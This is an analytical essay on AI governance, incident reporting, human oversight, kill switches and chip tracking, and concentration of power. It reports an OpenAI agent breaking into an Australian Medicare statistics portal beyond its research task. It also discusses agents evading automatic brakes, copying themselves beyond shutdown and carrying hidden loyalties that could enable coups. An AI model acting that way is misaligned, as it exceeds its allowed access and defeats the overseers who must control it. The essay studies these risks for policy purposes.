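In the United States, California's law SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic says the principles behind its own policy and similar ones helped shape these laws. If so, a voluntary promise had a lasting effect even though Anthropic later withdrew the strongest part of it. The weakness of such laws is that developers write much of the standard themselves, so a company that lowers its ambitions may have a lower standard to meet.

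Illinois will require audits, but only from 2028. Whether that is soon enough depends on an assumption about how fast AI will develop. If AI spreads over decades, two years of preparation are harmless and may produce better auditors. If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, the audits will begin after they were most needed.

### Why preparation gets too little money

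Even a well-meaning government tends to prepare too little, because whoever pays for preparation receives only a small part of the benefit. Suppose an emergency team would cost an AI company $10 million and save society $50 million in expected losses, of which the company's share is $2 million. Society would gain $40 million overall, but the company would lose $8 million, so it doesn't hire the team. Every other company faces the same choice and hopes someone else will pay.

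Mengesha adds that vague plans can be useful to a company. A clear trigger limits what its managers can do later, while ambiguity gives them bargaining power with regulators and rivals. He also expects that without steady funding, warning systems will decay into occasional check-ins that provide no early warning.

Politicians face a similar problem, since they pay for preparation out of this year's budget and a successor may get the credit. They also can't easily prove that preparation prevented a disaster. Punishing a company after an attack is easier to justify, because there is a known victim and an obvious suspect. This may explain why California was willing to sue even though it has much to lose from a weaker AI industry. Its lawsuit is therefore better evidence that governments will enforce laws after an incident than that they will pay to prevent one.

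### Would a crisis create the will to act?

Supporters of ambitious measures can reply that low political will today is a poor predictor of what governments would do after a disaster. The COVID-19 pandemic is good evidence for this. In January 2020, hardly anyone would have predicted that democracies would soon order people to stay at home. The US Congress passed about $2 trillion in relief in late March, roughly two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

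American AI policy has also changed quickly without a disaster. In January 2025 Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had imposed reporting requirements. In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine the most advanced models before release. A few months earlier, Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from the general public because of its hacking ability. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the June order as an apparent reaction to the cybersecurity risks of such models. In September the United States and China agreed, despite their rivalry, to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and a wider dialogue on the technology, Axios reported.

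But alarm doesn't reliably produce stricter rules. The attack on Hugging Face was more serious than the arrival of a model that Anthropic had withheld, yet the White House followed it with what Trump called "self-policing". Crowell & Moring describe this as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. Similarly, Anthropic had expected support for government action to grow as models became more capable, but concluded that this wasn't happening by itself.

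Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, so these cases don't show how governments would react to an AI disaster that killed thousands of people. They are more informative about near misses, after which governments seem readiest to take steps that are cheap, voluntary or already within their powers. Planners who expect a warning shot to produce a licensing law or an international halt are therefore assuming a much bigger shock than the one in July, or a government that reacts differently.

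### Preparing for political will that may come later

Some measures need political will now. A licensing law, for example, does little unless officials enforce it from the start. Other measures, such as training inspectors, build capacity for a time when governments are more willing to act.

| Measure | What it needs now | How it can lose its value |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for powerful models | A legislature and a regulator willing to confront companies | Officials don't enforce it |
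| Binding pause | Several governments willing to accept large costs | One of them withdraws |
| Trained technical staff in government | A modest budget | Staff leave for better-paid jobs |
| Draft laws with stated triggers | A few lawyers and engineers | The technology changes and nobody revises the drafts |
| Equipment for monitoring data centres | Research funding and cooperation from chipmakers | New chips don't work with it |
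| Channel for incidents between rival powers | A limited agreement | One side stops answering |

Someone who is quite pessimistic about governments could still support stored capacity. In the break-even test used for the reporting rule, the chance that stored capacity works is the chance of a serious incident multiplied by the chance that political will follows. Suppose that preparation costs 2 units and would bring 100 if governments used it, and that a serious incident has a 20% chance. Preparation would then break even with political will following only one in ten such incidents.

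Preparation matters most if public attention is short-lived. Suppose voters demand action for nine months after a disaster, but a government needs eighteen months to recruit and train inspectors. The inspectors will be ready nine months after most voters have stopped demanding action, and a new minister may already be looking for savings. A government that had trained inspectors beforehand could send them into data centres while it still had public support.

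The pandemic illustrates this difference within one country. The US Congress wanted to get money both to the general public and to unemployed people, and it funded both efforts. The tax authority already had bank details for millions of people and began paying them within weeks of the relief law. Many unemployed people waited much longer, because state offices had to process a flood of claims on decades-old computer systems.

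How long stored capacity lasts depends partly on its legal form. A president can cancel an executive order without Congress, and the one Trump revoked in January 2025 had lasted fifteen months. Kolt and colleagues expected the EU's AI Act to be difficult to amend, though it allows officials to update some provisions. But less than two years after the Act came into force, European legislators amended it to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems. A statute can protect an agency's powers from a sudden change of government, but the agency still needs a budget every year to keep staff who know how to use those powers.

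## Can people respond fast enough?

An agency with legal powers, experts and a budget can still act too late. When an AI system does something dangerous, people have to detect that something has happened, understand what it was and how serious it is, get someone with authority to decide on a response, and carry it out. They have to complete all four stages before the harm is irreversible.

An AI agent also has to assess a situation, choose and act, but it can do this many times a minute, day and night. In June 2026, one agent gave up on one Australian government website and broke into another before most of the staff were awake. The company that ran the agent took 84 days to tell the government.

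### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to describe a breach by an OpenAI agent. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get unpublished data from a national health institute and failed. It then got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurer Medicare. There it read program files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records.

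| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw in the portal | 89 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator find out | 93 |
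| 24 September | Australians find out | 98 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 110 |

Detection took up to 55 of the 84 days, about two thirds. The evidence was in OpenAI's records from the start, but nobody looked until the attack on Hugging Face prompted a review of past activity. The Australian government never detected the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would ask why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

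OpenAI chose to wait the other 29 days. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. On 1 September Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister and didn't raise the matter, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which cites Guardian Australia. The email eventually went to an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day.

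These delays need different remedies. To detect a breach sooner, a company has to monitor its agents while they work, and website owners have to notice intruders. A legal reporting deadline wouldn't speed up detection, but it could have removed most of the 29 days. The government was responsible for the nine days that the news took to reach the prime minister's office. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, had recommended that the US government hold regular drills and set up a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, either of which would have helped in Canberra.

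Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates. It would also monitor models more closely during training, and was reviewing agent tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The closer monitoring matters most, because faster notice couldn't have stopped a break-in that was over by early morning. It would only have let Services Australia repair the portal before someone more malicious found the same flaw.

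### What the reporting deadlines require

The EU's code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act each give AI developers a fixed time to report serious incidents. The EU code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to comply with the AI Act. The RAISE Act's reporting rules are not yet in force. The EU code's text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, SB 53's is on the legal site Counsel Stack, and the RAISE Act's reporting rules are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

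| Rule | Incident | Deadline | The clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU code | A person's death | 10 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
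| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | concludes that one has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe it |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | discovers the risk |

If OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach on 12 August, its deadline would have been 15 August under New York's 72-hour limit, 17 August under the EU's five-day limit and 27 August under California's 15-day limit. All three dates are at least two weeks before the email.

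However, the two American laws probably wouldn't have covered the breach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident by four cases. Three require death, injury or a catastrophe, and a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to Kodama and Chen's (2026) guide for staff at AI companies, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, California's list is much the same. The EU code does cover cyberattacks, though lawyers could dispute whether this one was serious enough.

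The reports also go to the wrong place for a quick repair. Under the EU code, developers report to the European AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities. In California and New York, they report to a state office, which may pass the information on but doesn't have to. None of these reporting rules requires the developer to tell the organisation whose computers its agent has entered.

Every reporting deadline in the table depends on what the developer knows, so a company that never reads its logs never has to report. Reading them is expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data. Under either American law, the maximum fine for a first failure to report is $1 million, about the cost of two days of that search.

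Services Australia's record shows that a deadline can achieve little by itself. Auditors found that the agency processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, even though it had legal duties and plenty of practice. The number of privacy incidents roughly tripled in four years.

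### Measures that wait for a person

Slow reporting can still be useful because much of its value is in preventing the next incident, but other measures have to work while the harm is happening.

Human approval means that an agent asks a person before it takes a risky step. Suppose 1,000 agents each ask once every ten minutes. Together they make 100 requests a minute, and a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each can handle two a minute. A company running these agents needs 50 reviewers on duty day and night, or it has to let the agents wait, which removes much of the reason for using them. The cheaper options are to have agents ask less often or reviewers work faster.

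Relying on an emergency committee assumes that senior people can meet and agree before the situation changes. They might manage this within hours if someone calls a meeting. But in the Medicare case, the national cyber security coordinator, an obvious person to call one, heard about the incident nine days after the first email.

Patching, the repair of known software flaws, is slow at the action stage. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and fully fixed only about 54% of them during the year. That was tolerable when attackers also needed weeks to turn a published flaw into a working attack. AI agents that can do this in hours speed up only the attackers, unless defenders let AI install repairs as well as find flaws.

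### Do human overseers catch machine errors?

Even a reviewer with enough time may approve the wrong thing because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement. Researchers have measured this bias most carefully in medicine.

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others. They were free to ignore the advice, and their training had covered its weaknesses.

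An earlier experiment found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to 46%.

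Someone who approves an AI agent's actions may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one, and people often miss rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched images for a target object. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

*Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 93% of its requests. Most of those requests probably deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But approving so many requests leads people to stop reading them, and Anthropic gave this as a reason to let software make some of the decisions.

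These studies undermine any safety plan that counts human approval as a reliable barrier, but they don't show that approval is useless. The doctors with faulty advice still got most of their diagnoses right, and a supervisor who stops one dangerous action in three still prevents some harm. A company could test its reviewers by planting fake dangerous requests among the real ones, as airports do with images of weapons in luggage scans. Reviewers would then also see dangerous requests more often, which should keep them more alert.

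### The flash crash and the automatic brake

Financial markets met the speed problem earlier. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The two federal market regulators reconstructed the events in a joint report that September:

1. At 2:32 pm, in an already nervous market, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price.
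2. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly sold them again, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.
3. In the 15 seconds before 2:45:28, the price fell by 1.7%.
4. At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When it resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

The five-second pause was too short for a committee to meet or even for someone to make a telephone call. It worked because it broke the loop between the selling programs and gave buyers a chance to return. Individual shares had no such pause, and some sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. A market-wide halt would have begun only if the Dow Jones index had fallen 10%, and it fell a little over 9%.

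Within weeks, regulators introduced a five-minute trading pause for any large company's stock that moved 10% in five minutes. They later replaced it with moving price limits and lowered the trigger for a market-wide halt to 7%. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide halt stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days, and the market reopened each time.

### When the automatic system judges wrongly

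An automatic brake replaces the assumption that people can react in time with the assumption that the system will stop at the right times. Some later trading halts didn't meet that assumption. On 24 August 2015, the new American limits triggered 1,278 halts, many of them in funds that traders then struggled to value because shares held by the funds had also stopped trading. In January 2016, China introduced a halt that closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors rushed to sell before the halt could trap them, which made the fall faster, and on the rule's fourth day the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

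Markets are also an easy case, because everybody can see the price and an exchange can cancel a bad trade. No single measure like a price shows that an AI agent is doing harm, and some harms, such as the theft of a file, can't be undone. An agent may also learn what triggers the brake and stay just below that threshold.

Anthropic reported that its software wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of those in which the agent had overstepped, though the second figure comes from only 52 cases. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them dangerous. At those rates, the software would catch about eight of the ten, miss about two and block about 4,000 harmless actions. If it sends every alarm to a person, the response is again limited by human speed, and the reviewer sees about 480 false alarms for each real one.

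Whether to stop automatically therefore depends on what a mistaken stop costs. If a needless stop costs *c*, a missed attack costs *h*, and *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, stopping is better when

*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *h*)

If interrupting a research agent costs $100 and a break-in would cost $1 million, an alarm needs only about a 0.01% chance of being real to justify stopping the agent. The calculation is different for an AI system that runs a hospital's equipment, because a mistaken stop could kill someone. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts makes stopping the default but still leaves the judgement to people. Half an hour would have been enough in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but it might not have been enough at the Medicare portal.

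### Harms that leave time

Many serious harms are slow for reasons that AI doesn't change. Even with perfect instructions, a terrorist needs time to make a virus, and an epidemic takes weeks to spread. A government that uses AI to entrench itself needs months or years, and hidden data centres take a long time to build. A response that takes a week is fast enough for such dangers, and the people involved can do things that an automatic brake can't, such as notice that the rule itself is wrong.

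The two OpenAI incidents also support this case to some extent. The first sign of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack appeared two months beforehand, so the company had time to respond but didn't understand the sign soon enough. The Medicare agent set up no lasting access, as far as OpenAI could tell, and the flaw it used could still be repaired in September. In both cases people were slow mainly because they weren't looking or weren't talking to one another, which better organisation can fix.

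But a slow harm can begin with a fast step. An AI system might need only minutes to copy itself to computers outside its developer's control, even if it did nothing harmful for a year afterwards. People would have that year to respond, but they could no longer switch the system off. Developers can deliberately slow such steps, as banks do when they hold a large transfer overnight. An agent could read and draft at full speed but need two people's approval to copy a model, change its own permissions or reach a new outside system. Reviewers would then make a few important decisions a day instead of thousands of trivial ones. This works only if the developer has listed the dangerous steps correctly and the agent can't find a way around the wait.

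## Can those who hold the controls be trusted?

Requiring two people to approve the copying of an AI model prevents theft only if at least one of them is honest. Other safety measures need honesty on a much larger scale, because they give somebody the power to stop AI systems, watch people or control hardware, and rely on the holder to use it for everyone's safety.

### What these powers need from their holders

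The holder of such a power needs competence, good faith, and enough security to stop anyone else from stealing it or taking it over.

| Power | Likely holder | If the holder is incompetent | If the holder acts in bad faith | If someone steals the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down AI systems | An AI company, a government or several governments | Dangerous systems keep running, or hospitals lose systems they need | The holder switches off rivals' systems and keeps its own | An enemy can stop a country's AI during a crisis |
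| Surveillance for dangerous activity | Police, intelligence agencies, AI and cloud companies | Watchers miss plotters and accuse innocent people | The holder hunts political opponents | Foreign spies read everyone's records |
| Tracking chips | Chipmakers, with export officials checking | Smuggling continues | Officials punish some buyers and ignore others | Saboteurs get a map of data centres |
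| Disabling chips remotely | Chipmakers or export officials | A faulty command stops legal data centres | A government cuts off its critics | Hackers demand a ransom to switch the chips back on |

A measure often collapses when the people who control it are incompetent. When they act in bad faith or the controls are stolen, the usual result is reversal, because the power still works but serves somebody else. A dictator has little use for a stockpile of masks, but a system that finds 99% of terrorist cells could probably also find most groups planning a banned protest. Making the system more accurate would help him as much as it helped the police.

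Such a power has been stolen before. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders tapped the mobile phones of more than 100 people in Greece, including the prime minister. They did it by taking over the wiretapping function built into Vodafone Greece's equipment for lawful police use.

### Bostrom's case for surveillance

Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for powers of this kind in 2019, with his vulnerable world hypothesis. He thinks that if technology keeps advancing, somebody may discover something that would devastate civilisation by default. Only much stronger policing of individuals and much stronger cooperation between states could then prevent disaster. One of his examples is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries.

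He goes through the milder remedies and finds each of them too weak for that world:

1. Censorship only buys time, because others can rediscover the method.
2. Governments can't restrict the materials if every household already has them.
3. Punishment doesn't deter people who don't care whether they are caught.

The only remaining option is to stop attackers while they are still preparing. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty, which means over 8,000 people worldwide.

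To show what strong enough policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software looks for suspicious behaviour, and an officer checks whatever the software flags. The officer can question the wearer or send a drone. He estimates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, the whole world could be covered for less than 1% of global income.

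Bostrom also doesn't think governments can wait to build the system until they need it. It would take years to build, while the warning might come only days or hours before the first attack. They could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who wanted to use it. He also warns that better social control could protect despots from rebellion. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

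Bostrom has two replies to his own worry. Designers could make the system require permission from several independent parties. A careful system built in calm times might also prevent a worse one that a frightened government would build after an attack. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, and he limits his case to acts that almost everybody condemns. Surveillance of citizens also wouldn't stop their government from starting a war.

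Much depends on how many people want to cause a catastrophe. A critic in *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* thinks there are not many. The disagreement is easier to see in numbers:

successful attackers = (people willing and able to attack) × (share who get past the defences)

If one person in a million were willing to attack, there would be 8,000 attackers, and ordinary defences that stop 99% of them would let 80 through. If only one person in 100 million were willing, there would be 80 attackers, and the same defences would let about one through. Bostrom's argument for total surveillance therefore holds only if a weapon is easy to make, a fair number of people would use it, and there is no good local defence against it. AI might help create these conditions, but nobody has shown that it has.

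### The case against a single holder

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI would remove a long-standing check on people who hold power, their need for other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign, and employees can talk to the press. A leader whose soldiers and officials were AI systems trained to obey him wouldn't need anyone's agreement.

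Suppose, with invented numbers, that an illegal order needs 200 people to carry it out and that each has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is about 1 in 29,000. If five technicians and a large number of AI systems can do the same work, the chance rises to 77%. Both figures are rough because real people copy one another, but automation makes a large difference however the calculation is done. It would also weaken a safeguard in Bostrom's surveillance system, where the human officers who review the recordings could refuse to hunt the government's critics.

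Davidson and colleagues describe two other routes to a coup. Somebody might secretly train AI systems to serve him while they appear to serve the public, and those systems could pass the hidden loyalty on to the systems they help build. Or a few people might get exclusive use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and designing weapons. They might demand this access on security grounds, so the strict security that protects a model from thieves could also hide what its owners do with it.

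The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in these fields, well beyond the systems that existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote. They make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup. They don't oppose government power over AI, and they recommend more oversight of the leading developers, but they object to concentrating control of AI. They advise governments to avoid merging AI development into a single project unless other risks make it necessary, to buy military AI from several suppliers, and to make sure that no one person commands enough of it to seize power.

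Narayanan and Kapoor object that restricting AI concentrates power, and their objection doesn't depend on AI being superhuman. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they argue that many of the limits on AI's power should be placed where people use AI systems rather than in the systems themselves. Such limits also divide the power to refuse among many parties. A DNA supplier that abuses its right to refuse orders can delay some research, but it can't take over a country.

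Their approach is safer as long as scattered defences are good enough. If Bostrom's weapon appeared, thousands of suppliers and hospitals might not be able to contain it, and a government would be under great pressure to centralise. The danger of abuse therefore can't settle the matter alone, because someone who expects that weapon within ten years can accept everything Davidson and colleagues say about coups and still support more surveillance than they would like.

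### The fight over tracking chips

The United States is close to deciding how much control to have over AI chips after they are sold. Lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China. The first version gave the government 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. In March 2026 a House committee voted 42–0 for a softer version. It didn't force companies to install tracking technology or remote shutdown, and it let the Commerce Secretary waive some of the rules, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

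On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the final approval needed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or to monitor stocks of them. As of November, the Trump administration had not endorsed the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

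One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a trusted server at a known location contacts the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 500 kilometres away. If a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur is really in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, its reply would take at least 25 milliseconds.

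A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to the server but can't speed it up, so he can't easily make a distant chip look near. A slow reply is weaker evidence that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy. The method also assumes that nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip and put it in another device near the server.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't confirm his account.

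A prototype offers better evidence than a private conversation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* reports that a small team got location checks working on Nvidia's H100 chip within a few weeks, using publicly available software. Trade associations answer that the technology needs testing at global scale before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, calls this a Catch-22, since companies can't test tracking worldwide until they deploy it worldwide. The Foundation and the Fund both support the Act, but engineers can check the prototype.

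Nvidia has since weakened its own side's case. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the company said on 30 November that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which reports where their chips are so that the Commerce Department can audit them. This shows that tracking is feasible for customers who cooperate. Tracking is less useful against smugglers, who would leave the tool off, although an audit could reveal that their chips were missing.

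### Remote disabling is a different power

Nvidia objects more strongly to kill switches. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and points out that its chips run in medical scanners and air traffic radar. It distinguishes them from the feature that lets people erase a lost phone, which is optional and which the owner controls.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its chips contained backdoors. But the Greek wiretaps support Nvidia's argument. Nvidia's own example, the Clipper Chip, supports it less well. The chip was an American encryption device of the 1990s that let the government unscramble messages. Its most notorious flaw let users keep the encryption while shutting the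 government out, so the government would have lost its control, whereas the Greek control was turned against those it was meant to serve.

The Chip Security Act would let officials find a chip but not turn it off, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). A draft that the Washington think tank CSIS analysed in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* banned features that could disable chips without due process. It left more intrusive controls, such as slowing chips down, for a later study.

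Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would go further, requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to check it before going online. In 2025 he had already proposed stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Nvidia's objections are much stronger against such a licence than against location checks.

The force of a licensing system depends partly on how long each licence lasts. Suppose chips must renew every 30 days, with renewals spread evenly, and hackers shut down the licensing office for five days. About a sixth of the chips would stop working, whereas all of them would stop if licences were daily. Short licences catch smuggled chips sooner, but they also let a dishonest official cut off a newspaper's or a rival's data centre within a day, before a judge can review the complaint.

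The official would probably work for the Commerce Department, whose head the president chooses. Eastland describes President Trump as a close ally of Nvidia's chief executive, and reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a White House-backed lobbying effort that removed another chip bill from the defence package. A licensing office under that kind of pressure might be lenient with a favoured company and strict with its competitors.

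### When nobody uses the power

Safety measures sometimes fail because the people who hold the controls, though honest, don't use them. OpenAI staff had the authority to stop the tests on 27 June but let them continue. Transformer describes the office that enforces American export controls as extremely short of resources, so reports of missing chips could pile up unread. The Commerce Secretary could waive the tracking rules, if the final Act keeps that power.

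Shutdown powers are especially likely to go unused as AI spreads. If switching off a country's AI would cost $100 million a day, a minister might do it on a strong suspicion. If payments, hospitals and food deliveries came to depend on AI, raising the cost to $50 billion a day, she would want near certainty, which she might get too late. A switch that still works can therefore lose most of its value within a few years.

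A power its holder never uses can still be dangerous, because a thief or a worse successor may use it. A neglected remote switch is therefore more dangerous than a neglected list of chip locations.

### Four remedies and what they assume

Splitting the keys means several people must agree before anyone can use the power. Suppose each of five keyholders has a 10% chance of going along with an abuse and an 80% chance of acting in time in a real emergency.

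| Who must agree | Chance that an abuse succeeds | Chance of acting in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder alone | 10% | 80% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 94% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% |

Requiring three of five keyholders to agree is better on both counts than relying on one, provided the five decide independently. If one president appoints all five for their loyalty, the chance of abuse may be close to that with a single keyholder.

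People who hold the controls are more independent of each other when they are rivals. The AI Futures Project's Plan A uses this by letting American and Chinese auditors inspect each other's data centres. The auditors would have strong reason to report cheating by the other side, but much less reason to object if either government used its AI against its own citizens.

Courts can require evidence before anyone uses a power. This assumes that judges are independent, hear both sides and can make the government obey. From 2006 a secret American court ordered telephone companies to give the National Security Agency records of millions of Americans' calls, and it renewed the orders about every 90 days. It heard only the government's arguments. The public found out from a leak in 2013, and two years later an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. Davidson and colleagues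 imagine a similar weakness in a future court, which gives in to pressure from a popular president and lets him replace officials with loyal AI systems.

A public log of every use of the power would have exposed the telephone programme much earlier. But a log helps only if it is complete and someone who reads it can act on it. The intruders in Greece could turn off the log that recorded their commands. Surveillance also needs some secrecy, since a suspect who reads his own name in the log will hide the evidence. A government could publish the number of searches immediately and the details after two years, but by then it could already have used the searches to help it win an election.

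Sunset clauses end a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. They rely on legislators knowing how officials have used the power and feeling free to let it lapse. Congress renewed the law behind the telephone programme in 2010 and 2011, when the public knew nothing about the programme. After the leak, the next expiry date helped opponents force a change, and in June 2015 Congress ended the mass collection of records. The sunset clause was therefore useful only once somebody had broken the secrecy. An expiry date in a law also doesn't remove cameras from streets or switches from chips. Engineers would have to design the equipment to stop working when the law expires, and the government would have to let them.

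Plan A would eventually hand nuclear weapons over to aligned AI systems, which, as Astral Codex Ten explains, would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. This more unusual safeguard replaces trust in the president with trust in whoever trained the AI, and a secret loyalty in the AI would defeat it.

Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many protections on the way to seizing power. They expect some to survive because no single person can cancel them, and they want all of them in place before AI can help with a coup. They think powerful people might agree to this because nobody yet knows who will come out ahead, so even a president or a chief executive has cause to fear someone else's coup. That reason is strongest while several companies and governments are closely matched, and it weakens as soon as one of them is confident of winning.

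## Do many measures together fail for the same reason?

Split keys, courts and expiry dates work better together than alone, because one may stop an abuse that the others would not. Defence in depth applies the same idea to AI safety as a whole.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, explains that developers combine safeguards because each has limitations. It compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a danger gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up.

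### What a layer is worth

The argument for layers is a multiplication. If measures fail independently, then

chance that all fail = (chance that measure 1 fails) × (chance that measure 2 fails) × …

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) remarks that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If the layers fail independently, multiplying their failure rates gives an answer. Five measures that each fail 20% of the time have a 0.2^5 chance of all failing together, which is 0.032%, or about 1 in 3,000.

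Now suppose that all five rest on a shared assumption, which fails 10% of the time and disables them all. The chance of joint failure becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2^5 ≈ 10%

This is more than 300 times as high, and improving the five measures would hardly change it, because they would all fail together 10% of the time even if they worked perfectly whenever the assumption held. Adding a sixth measure that is just as reliable but needs the same assumption lowers the figure only from 10.03% to 10.01%, while adding one that works only half the time but doesn't need the assumption lowers it to about 5%.

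A company that wrongly puts the risk at 1 in 3,000 might release a model it would have held back had it known the risk was 1 in 10.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Whether real safety techniques share their weaknesses is a separate matter from the arithmetic. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for training AI systems to behave well. They looked at seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing:

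- Cost: developers can't or won't pay for safety, for example by accepting a less capable system.
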